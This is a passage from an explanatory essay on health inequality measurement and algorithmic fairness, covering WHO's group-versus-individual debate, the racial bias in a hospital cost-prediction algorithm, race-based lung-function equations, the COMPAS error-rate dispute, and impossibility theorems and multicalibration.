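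| | Variance across individuals | Gap between the group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 4 years |
| Country B | 25 | 0 years |

WHO's approach would rank A as the more equal country. That ranking correctly describes how far individuals differ, but most people would see A's inequality as more clearly unjust. Asada and Hedemann add that WHO should agree, since it thought governments were responsible for reducing any inequality they could do something about, and a state can stop discriminating.

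They also rejected the claim that measuring individuals is value-free. Measuring how much the heights of trees vary in different forests would not show which forest is better. WHO put its measure into a ranking of health systems, so it must have thought that more equal health is better. Gakidou and colleagues had listed several value judgements behind the measure. One is whether to measure absolute or relative inequality, which researchers cannot decide from the data alone. Suppose that the average health expectancy is 20 years in one population and 60 in another, that the gaps between people are the same in both, and that in each we could transfer 5 years from the healthiest person to the least healthy. An absolute measure would fall equally in both, but the Gini coefficient, which divides the average gap by the mean, would fall three times as far in the first.

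### Equality of whom?

Philosophers had long debated what should be equal, such as income, welfare or opportunity. In *Equality of Whom?* (2001), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked whom we should compare, and criticized the WHO proposal. She argued that comparing social groups helps to reveal structural injustice, which a list of individuals ranked by health does not show. Structural injustice arises when laws, institutions and everyday habits combine to limit what people in a social position can do. Suppose two men each lose ten years of healthy life, one to a rare disease that could strike anyone and the other to dust from mining, the only work open to his ethnic group. A measure of individual inequality counts the two losses equally, but only the second is evidence of how the society treats people.

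Young thought that a gap between groups does not prove injustice by itself. One must also find that the group does worse in several respects over time and explain how social arrangements produce this pattern. The argument therefore depends on causes. It can succeed even if all that ultimately matters is how individual lives go, so it does not support the remainder thesis.

Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), defends the individualist view that inequality is bad because some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, which gives those people, rather than their groups, a complaint. An invented example shows the appeal of this view. Group X has members at welfare levels 2 and 8, and group Y has members at 5 and 9, so their averages are 5 and 7. Raising X's better-off member from 8 to 12 brings both averages to 7, which closes the gap between the groups. But the person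 at 2 has gained nothing, and now has a larger complaint against someone in her own group.

Daniel Hausman also starts from individuals, but reaches a conclusion more favourable to comparing groups. He wrote *Health Inequalities and Why They Matter* with Asada and Hedemann, and developed his own view in *What's Wrong with Health Inequalities?* (2007). In Hausman's view, justice concerns how people fare overall, and health is only one part of that. A man with a bad heart may have a loving family and a large fortune, so his poor health alone does not show that he is worse off than his neighbours. Other goods are much less likely to make up for poor health when the people in poor health also have the least money and power. A gap in health between social classes is therefore better evidence of unjust inequality between individuals than a measure of how health varies across individuals.

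Nir Eyal tried to reconcile the two traditions in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology* (2018), where he observed that philosophers usually compare individuals and epidemiologists usually compare groups. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate what makes inequality bad from how we find out about it. Temkin's view concerns the first, and someone who holds it can still compare groups to learn which individuals are worse off and why. But the two views still disagree about some cases. In the example with groups X and Y, someone who thought equality between groups mattered in itself would have to count the change as an improvement in at least one respect. That judgment is not absurd if the groups are men and women and the gap came from discrimination. An individualist can explain its appeal by supposing that the discrimination has ended, which would benefit individuals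 in ways the welfare figures might not yet reflect.

### After the dispute

WHO's emphasis on individuals lasted from 1998 to 2003, according to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization’s underlying equity discourses*. Before that, WHO had defined equity as reducing disparities between groups. *Inequalities in health* notes that WHO now recommends that countries report health indicators separately for different groups. *Inequality in Utilization of Maternal Healthcare Services in Low‑ and Middle‑Income Countries* lists the measures WHO recommends for this purpose. The simplest are the difference and the ratio between two groups, usually the most and least advantaged. Others, such as the concentration index, use data on everyone from the poorest to the richest to measure how far illness or death is concentrated at one end.

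These measures can also give conflicting results. Suppose child mortality falls from 100 to 60 per 1,000 among the poorest fifth of families, and from 50 to 25 among the richest. The difference falls from 50 deaths per 1,000 to 35, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4. WHO and the World Bank advise using several measures together.

Researchers have continued to measure inequality between individuals, often alongside comparisons of groups. *The contribution of educational inequalities to lifespan variation* reports that the ages at death of two men in the same European country differ by about 7.5 to 10.5 years on average, and examines how much of the variation in lifespan comes from differences between educational groups. If two equally large groups have life expectancies 6 years apart, and lifespans within each have a standard deviation of 12 years, the gap accounts for only about 6% of the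 total variance. Closing the gap by raising the lower life expectancy would hardly change how much lifespans vary, but members of the worse-off group would live 6 years longer on average.

Ramos, Flores and colleagues (2020), in *Leave no child behind*, used data on 1.7 million children in 67 developing countries to study inequality in the risk of dying before age five, within and between groups. They objected, much as Murray had, that children from the same social and economic group can face different risks. But they also set out to identify the populations left behind as average national mortality fell, the information Braveman and her colleagues had said a health minister needs.

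## Medical need compared across racial groups

To help the sickest people first, a health service needs a measure of illness that means the same thing in every group. American hospitals have sometimes used measures whose meaning varied by race. One hospital algorithm estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their care, although hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Lung tests raised a different problem, because doctors compared patients with the average for their own race.

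### A score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to calculate a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital referred the rest of those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

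At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

This happened because the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations. Poorer patients may find it harder to reach a clinic or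 take time off work, and some Black patients distrust doctors or face prejudice from them. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem. Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients, because they had more chronic conditions (an average of 1.9, compared with 1.2). Someone who saw only the spending might have thought the hospital was already doing more for its Black patients.

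### Four invented patients

Suppose that a hospital spends $3,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost | Place by illness | Place by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient A | 6 | $12,000 | 1 | 2 |
| White patient B | 5 | $15,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Black patient C | 4 | $8,000 | 3 | 4 |
| White patient D | 3 | $9,000 | 4 | 3 |

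Ranking by cost puts the two Black patients in the right order relative to each other, and does the same for the two white patients. But it gets two of the four comparisons between a Black patient and a white patient wrong. If the programme has one place, B gets it instead of A, who is sicker. If it has two places, the right patients happen to get them. If it has three, D gets the last one instead of C, who is sicker.

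The correlation between cost and illness is perfect within each group and still 0.65 among all four patients, so a developer could easily think that cost was a good substitute for illness. If the hospital spends p dollars per condition on members of a group, then

conditions = cost / p

A white patient whose care costs $12,000 has four conditions, while a Black patient whose care costs the same has six. Predicting cost more accurately or adding data on more patients would not remove this difference, because the whole group shares the error, as when everyone in a country exaggerates their happiness. The hospital could correct the costs if it knew p for each group, but it would have to measure illness in some other way to find p.

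The summary thesis can accommodate this case, because cost already misjudges A against B, who are individuals.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working algorithm would probably not achieve that increase, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance.

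They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
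| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the number of Black patients among those given the highest priority, even though none of the algorithms used race. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if it had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

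The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm's target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting cost was reasonable if the purpose was to save money, but to do the most good, the hospital needed to compare how much each patient's welfare would improve with extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will gain most, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not test this assumption. Counting conditions also gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one. Illness was a better guide to need than cost, but the study does not establish how much each patient needed. It also does not settle which standard of fairness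 an algorithm should meet, since auditors may compare error rates instead of how ill people with the same score are.

### Comparing lungs with the average for one's race

A litre of air is the same amount for every patient, but doctors have to decide how many litres are enough. In a common test, a patient blows into a spirometer as hard as possible, and the machine records how much air comes out in the first second. Healthy people's results vary with height, age and sex, so doctors compare each result with the expected value for healthy non-smokers who match the patient in all three. They commonly diagnose an impairment if the result is lower than those of 95% of these healthy people, which means more than 1.645 standard deviations below the expected value.

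For decades, the equations for the expected value also included race. Suppose that two male veterans, one Black and one white, have the same age and height. The Black veteran blows out 2.8 litres and the white veteran 3.0. For men of their age and height, the expected value is 3.3 litres if the equation is for Black men, 3.8 if it is for white men and 3.6 if it ignores race. The standard deviation is 0.4 litres in all three cases.

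| Veteran | Compared with | Lower limit of normal | Share of expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 2.8 litres | Black men | 2.64 litres | 85% | Normal |
| White, 3.0 litres | White men | 3.14 litres | 79% | Impaired |
| Black, 2.8 litres | All men | 2.94 litres | 78% | Impaired |
| White, 3.0 litres | All men | 2.94 litres | 83% | Normal |

The Department of Veterans Affairs gives its lowest disability rating for lung disease to veterans who blow out 71–80% of the expected volume in the first second. Under the race-specific references, only the white veteran qualifies on this measure, although he can blow out more air than the Black veteran. Under the common reference, only the Black veteran qualifies.

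In 2022, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of researchers, introduced equations that do not include race. They in effect use a weighted average across racial groups, so they raise the expected lung function for some people and lower it for others. Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing* describes how Raj Manrai and his colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States switched to the new equations.

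Manrai's team estimated in 2024 that 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. Findings of impairment not caused by obstructed airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

### Harmless difference or lasting damage

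The case for group norms rests on an analogy with height. Short people have smaller lungs than tall people without being ill, and a doctor who ignored height would misdiagnose many of them. If Black people have smaller lungs on average for equally harmless reasons, ignoring race would lead to the same mistake. *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* reports that people have long attributed the difference to genes and body proportions, but it cites evidence that body proportions do not explain it.

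A wrong diagnosis could harm a person's medical care or career. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that doctors use lung tests when planning chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, and that the results can affect whether someone may work as a firefighter. A Black firefighter with healthy lungs might lose his job because of a standard meant to help him. Manrai's team estimated that the switch could change 2.28 million people's eligibility for such work.

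Critics of group norms reply that polluted air and poor nutrition in childhood are more plausible causes than innate differences. If they are right, comparing Black patients with one another conceals the damage. Suppose that pollution cost every Black man in the example 0.5 litres, and that the average would otherwise have been 3.8. A man who would have blown out 3.3 litres now manages only 2.8. His distance from the average for Black men, in standard deviations, would have been

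(3.3 − 3.8) / 0.4 = −1.25

and it is now

(2.8 − 3.3) / 0.4 = −1.25

The test gives the same result as if he had lost nothing. Comparing people with their own group removes any difference that the whole group shares, whether it is harmless or not. If genes account for some of the difference and pollution for the rest, neither reference is quite right, because the group norm misses the damage from pollution and the common reference may count a harmless difference as an impairment.

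Researchers can test the two views by following people's health. If the average difference is harmless, a Black person and a white person who are equally far below their own group's average should do equally well. If health depends on the volume of air itself, people with the same volume should do equally well. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites research in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, which supports the second prediction.

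*Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* used national survey data from 2007 to 2012. Based on the volume of air people could breathe out in the first second, 9.3% of Black people had an impairment under the Black reference and 36.9% under the white one. Compared with Black people who were normal under the white reference, those who were normal only under the Black reference had a 48% higher rate of breathlessness and almost double the mortality. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with smaller volumes tend to do worse than others of their own race. We would expect some difference even if the gap between the racial averages were harmless.

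The survey also found that Black and white people who were normal under the white reference had similarly good prospects. If the average difference were harmless, these Black people should have had unusually healthy lungs and done better than the white people. This finding is more telling, but it is not conclusive either, because poverty or worse medical care could have cancelled out such an advantage.

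Manrai's team compared how well the race-based and race-neutral equations predicted symptoms, illness and death. For death, they calculated the chance that a person who died had a worse result than a person who did not. Switching equations changed such figures by at most about one percentage point. If the difference in lung function between racial groups were harmless, we would expect adding race to help identify who will become ill, but it does little. However, these figures measure only how well each equation ranks people, not where normal lung function ends, so we cannot use them to estimate how many of the white people who would lose a diagnosis are healthy.

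### Medical practice in 2025 and 2026

The American Thoracic Society, the professional body for American lung specialists, recommended the race-neutral equations in April 2023, but adoption has been incomplete. In the radio report *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026), broadcast in June, WBUR asked why doctors were still using race-adjusted tests. In September 2026, 27 experts agreed on ten things to record with every spirometry test. They did not agree to require ethnicity, partly because it is hard to define consistently worldwide, according to Europa Press' *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse* (2026). They also warned against automatically attributing differences between populations to ethnicity.

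Other specialties have also begun removing race from their formulas. In March 2026, American heart specialists replaced a risk calculator that included the patient's race with one that uses kidney health, diabetes and postcode, according to a doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). Twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area agreed to drop race from four algorithms. After they changed their kidney equation, 721 patients joined or moved up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*.

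Leaving race out can also harm Black patients. HealthDay's *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a study by Xiaoshuang Feng and colleagues of 641,830 people who had smoked. Eleven of the sixteen models they tested predicted fewer than three quarters of the lung cancers that occurred among Black participants. Feng and colleagues support including race in such models. Their position is consistent with removing race from lung tests. Including race in a cancer model can bring its predictions closer to the number of cancers that occur. Including it in a lung test lowers the volume of air that doctors expect from a Black patient, and no data on illness show that the lower volume is healthy.

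### American rules on decision tools

A 2024 federal regulation prohibits hospitals and insurers from discriminating through the tools they use to make decisions about patients, including tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination telehealth and AI*. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, such as a race-based lung equation. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so this duty would probably not cover it, although the general prohibition might. A court struck down parts of the 2024 rules in October 2025, but those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing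 prohibition against gender identity discrimination* (2026).

Other federal rules became weaker in 2026. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers organisations receiving federal money. A practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but harms one group more than others. Predicting cost instead of illness had this effect, which can happen without anyone intending it.

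The department also dropped requirements to manage the risks of decision tools in certified health-record software and to give users information about the sources behind the tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 28 December 2026 and that developers may still have duties under discrimination law. A hospital could still check for the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, but it would need to know what its algorithm predicts and compare the scores with its own records of patients' health and race.

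## The COMPAS risk score: equal error rates or similar treatment

Obermeyer and colleagues tested a hospital algorithm by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, came close to passing a similar test, but critics called it biased because its mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants.

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, calculates the score from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or officials take from criminal records. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

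### What ProPublica found

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with defendants' later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

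| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high scores among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low scores among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with medium or high scores who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The share of a group that reoffends is its base rate. The third row gives the false positive rates and the fourth the false negative rates. The differences in both rates disadvantaged Black defendants. Those who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to be rated high risk, and those who did reoffend were less likely to be rated low risk.

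Chouldechova (2017) recounts the replies in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where the two figures are close. A medium or high score meant roughly the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one, a property called predictive parity. Another group of critics showed that COMPAS was also about equally well calibrated, meaning that similar shares of Black and white defendants reoffended at each score from 1 to 10.

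ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 805 Black and 349 white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided these numbers by all the defendants in each group who did not reoffend, which gives 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe divided them by all the defendants in each group with medium or high scores, which gives 37% and 41%, so by this measure mistakes were slightly more common among white defendants. A defendant who knows he will not reoffend has reason to care about the first pair of figures, while a judge who sees only the score needs the second. People could know every defendant's score and record and still disagree about which group COMPAS treated worse, just as they can disagree about which summary rule to use. Such disagreement is compatible with the summary thesis.

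ProPublica also mistakenly kept some people who reoffended but had been scored too recently to have two full years of records, while dropping similar people who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall share who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. If those rates stay the same, correcting the mistake would lower the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended from 61% to about 52%. The two groups' error rates are still unequal after the correction, but a medium or high score was a weaker sign that someone would reoffend than ProPublica's figures suggest.

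### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova showed that a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates whenever the groups' base rates differ, unless it makes no false positives. Take a group of N defendants with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The argument uses three more quantities:

- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
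- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags as risky.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

The tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN reoffenders and wrongly flags FPR(1 − p)N other people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so

FPR(1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)pN

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

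FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups. The last two factors are then 0.667 and 0.65, and their product is 0.433. With a base rate of 0.51, the first factor is 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, and the false positive rate is about 45%. With a base rate of 0.39, the first factor is 0.39/0.61, or 0.64, and the false positive rate is about 28%. The gap of 17 points comes entirely from the base rates. The gap in Broward County was larger, at 21 points, because COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

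The identity applies at any cutoff. Some of ProPublica's critics thought that only scores above 7 should count as predictions of reoffending, and Chouldechova found that the error rates were still clearly unequal at that cutoff.

A court that wanted equal false positive rates would face a tradeoff. If it kept positive predictive value (PPV) the same for both groups and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white level, the tool would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. It could instead let PPV differ and use a higher cutoff for Black defendants. Chouldechova thinks letting PPV differ may sometimes be best, but with separate cutoffs, a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

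The harm from unequal error rates depends on what officials do with the scores. Suppose a medium or high score added a year to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve 0.21 years more than white defendants on average, because their false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher. Among people who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve 0.20 years more. If officials instead used high scores to offer job training or drug treatment, the same errors would give Black defendants more help than white defendants.

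### Arrests and crimes

The identity takes the base rates as given, but COMPAS's predictions were checked against arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that half the members of each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records would show base rates of 40% and 30%. A tool that predicted arrests accurately would rate the first group as riskier, even though its members were no more likely to reoffend.

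Arrests would then misrepresent crime just as spending misrepresented illness in the hospital algorithm. An auditor who checked for predictive parity or equal error rates would not detect this, because both checks rely on the same arrest records.

### Kleinberg's theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores that express probabilities, without using a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

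- Calibration within groups means that among members of either group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class means that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not reoffend.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

We can see why from the averages. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

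px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. For example, if x is 0.6 and y is 0.4, the base rate has to be 50%, so a group with a base rate of 39% cannot have these averages. The formula for p/(1 − p) fails only when prediction is perfect, meaning x is 1 and y is 0. COMPAS was far from perfect. ProPublica estimates that the COMPAS risk categories put two randomly chosen defendants in the right order about 64% of the time.

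Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions hold approximately, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. Like Chouldechova's identity, this result is mathematical, so it applies to a judge's private estimates and to any future algorithm. ProPublica's percentages come from one county's use of one tool in 2013 and 2014, so we can't infer from them how large the gap would be with a newer tool. But if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the three conditions will fail.

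### Treating similar people similarly

The criteria so far are forms of group fairness, which requires some statistic of a tool's decisions to be equal across groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead proposed individual fairness, the principle that a decision-maker should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand.

To make this precise, they give every pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y), from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are completely different. The decision-maker assigns each person a probability of each outcome, written M(x). The distance condition is

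D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the only outcomes are detention and release, D is the difference between two people's chances of detention. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has a 30% chance of detention, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

A court could satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance of detention, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful rule that satisfies it. A firm cutoff can violate the condition. Suppose the distance between two defendants is the difference in their risk, and a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. It would detain a defendant at 51% and release one at 49%, although the condition allows their chances of detention to differ by at most 2 percentage points. The court could comply by making detention gradually more likely as risk rises, but chance would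 then decide whether some people are jailed.

Deciding who is similar is harder. Two defendants with two previous arrests each may have behaved differently if one lives where police stop people far more often. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distances one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator might set the distances or a civil rights organisation might propose them, and that they should be public and open to revision. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that the principle is empty until someone defines similarity, and that defining it requires a view about what is fair. This seems right, although the principle still rules out arbitrary treatment once people have agreed on the distances.

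It is often harder to compare defendants from different groups than from the same group, just as it was harder to compare a Finn with an Icelander than with another Finn. Dwork and colleagues allow for this in what they call fair affirmative action, which keeps the distance condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. They match members of the smaller group with members of the larger one, keeping the total distance between matches as small as possible while covering the larger group evenly. Each member of the smaller group then receives the treatment given to his matches. Both groups get each outcome at nearly the same rate, and similar members of the same group still receive similar treatment.

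### How each criterion can hold while the other fails

In an invented example, two groups each have 100 defendants. In group A, 50 people have an 80% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 20% risk. In group B, 20 people have the higher risk and 80 have the lower one. The distance between two people is 0 if their risks are the same and 1 if they differ. At each level of risk, exactly half of the people who will reoffend, and exactly half of those who will not, were born on odd-numbered dates.

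| Whom the court detains | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Same treatment for people with the same risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an 80% risk | 20% | 6% | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Everyone with an odd-numbered birthday | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |

Detaining everyone with an 80% risk satisfies the distance condition. But it detains 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, compared with 4 of 68 in group B. Detaining people by birthday makes the error rates equal, but two people with the same risk can receive opposite treatment. A coin toss for each defendant would satisfy both criteria, since everyone would have the same chance of detention, but it would be useless for protecting the public.

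Dwork and colleagues worked out how far individual fairness allows groups' detention rates to differ. The limit is the smallest average distance between partners when each member of A is paired with a member of B. We can pair 20 high-risk people in A with 20 in B, and 50 low-risk people in A with 50 in B, which leaves 30 mismatched pairs. The average distance is 0.3, so the detention rates can differ by at most 30 points. Detaining everyone with an 80% risk reaches this limit, because it jails 50% of A and 20% of B. Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal detention rates only if the groups contain nearly the same mix of people.

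They also describe how an employer could abuse equal interview rates. It might interview as many minority candidates as its auditors expect but deliberately invite weak ones, then cite their poor performance as a reason not to hire from the group. The strongest minority candidates would lose their chance at the job even though the interview rates were equal.

### Subgroups inside fair-looking groups

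Group statistics can also look fair when unfair treatment of different subgroups cancels out. Suppose a county has 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women, and a tool flags every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. It flags half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checked race and sex separately would find equal rates.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. There are too many combinations of characteristics to check every one for it. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define over a million combinations, most of which would contain nobody in a county the size of Broward. Some of the small subgroups that remain would have extreme rates by chance.

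Kearns and colleagues instead require fairness across a large collection of subgroups that simple rules can define, and tolerate larger gaps in smaller subgroups. They proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally equivalent to a standard learning problem. If the tool flags half the population but flags members of some subgroup much more often, membership of that subgroup helps predict whom the tool flags. Conversely, a rule that predicts the tool's decisions better than chance picks out a subgroup that the tool treats differently. The learning problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often solve it well enough in practice.

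They also designed a training method in which a learner program searches for accurate decisions and an auditor program searches for the worst-treated subgroup. The learner adjusts to what the auditor finds, and the process repeats. If each program can solve its task, they converge on the best mixture of decision rules that is fair to all the subgroups in the collection.

The example with four subgroups proves that hidden gaps are possible, and experiments have also found them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making algorithms fair often equalised results for the main groups but left substantial gaps for combinations of them. Those experiments tested the methods of their time, so they don't establish how often current systems have such gaps.

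Calibration can fail in a similar way. In Broward County, a high COMPAS score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, but a higher risk for men than for women. ProPublica estimates that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues therefore proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires scores to be calibrated in every large group in a collection, even when the groups overlap. A developer can start with any scores, look for a group in which some score is wrong, correct it, and repeat. Suppose 30% of the young women with a score of 50% reoffend. Changing their score to 30% lowers their average squared error by (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. Each correction reduces the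 total error, which cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop if the developer ignores very small groups and very small errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the resulting tool needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

Multicalibration helps people whom broad averages misrepresent, but it does not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Multicalibrated scores are still calibrated for both Black and white defendants, so by Kleinberg's theorem they cannot also satisfy both balance conditions if the two groups' base rates differ.

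The groups also cannot shrink to single individuals because one person's record cannot show what his risk was, as with the risk of dying. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explains a similar limit on individual fairness, which is that nobody can guarantee the distance condition for every pair of people after seeing only a sample. The paper instead requires the condition to hold on average across many chosen sets of pairs, which makes individual fairness more like group fairness in practice.

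### Binns: the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness can express the same principles, and that what matters is why the groups differ. Suppose a college believes that applicants from one group score 100 points lower on an admissions test because of disadvantages they did not choose. That belief justifies either admitting equal shares of each group or adding 100 points to the disadvantaged group's scores and then treating similar applicants similarly.

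| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's records as they stand | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust the records for disadvantage, then compare | Equal rates of favourable decisions |

Binns adds that individual fairness does not treat anyone as a unique person either. An algorithm gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded characteristics, and it bases that result on what happened to similar people. On this account, the COMPAS dispute was over two group measures, and comparing individuals would not have avoided it.

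Poe and El Mestari reply that the conflict remains even after people clarify their values. If groups differ in the outcome that a tool predicts, accurate predictions will differ between them too, and making the predictions more similar will make them less accurate. They regard this as a fact about the population, regardless of how anyone describes it.

Both positions are partly right. Binns shows that people who disagree about fairness to groups and individuals may be disagreeing about the causes of inequality. But agreeing about the causes does not make calibration compatible with equal error rates. Adjusting for disadvantage is also easier to justify in college admissions than in bail decisions. A student who scored 1,500 despite great disadvantages may be as able as one who scored 1,600, so adjusting the score may help the college judge ability more accurately. If poverty makes a defendant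 more likely to commit a robbery, he is still more likely to commit it when his poverty is unjust. The injustice may be a good reason to help him rather than jail him, but it is not a reason to change the estimate of his risk.

### Eva: individual fairness as a group criterion

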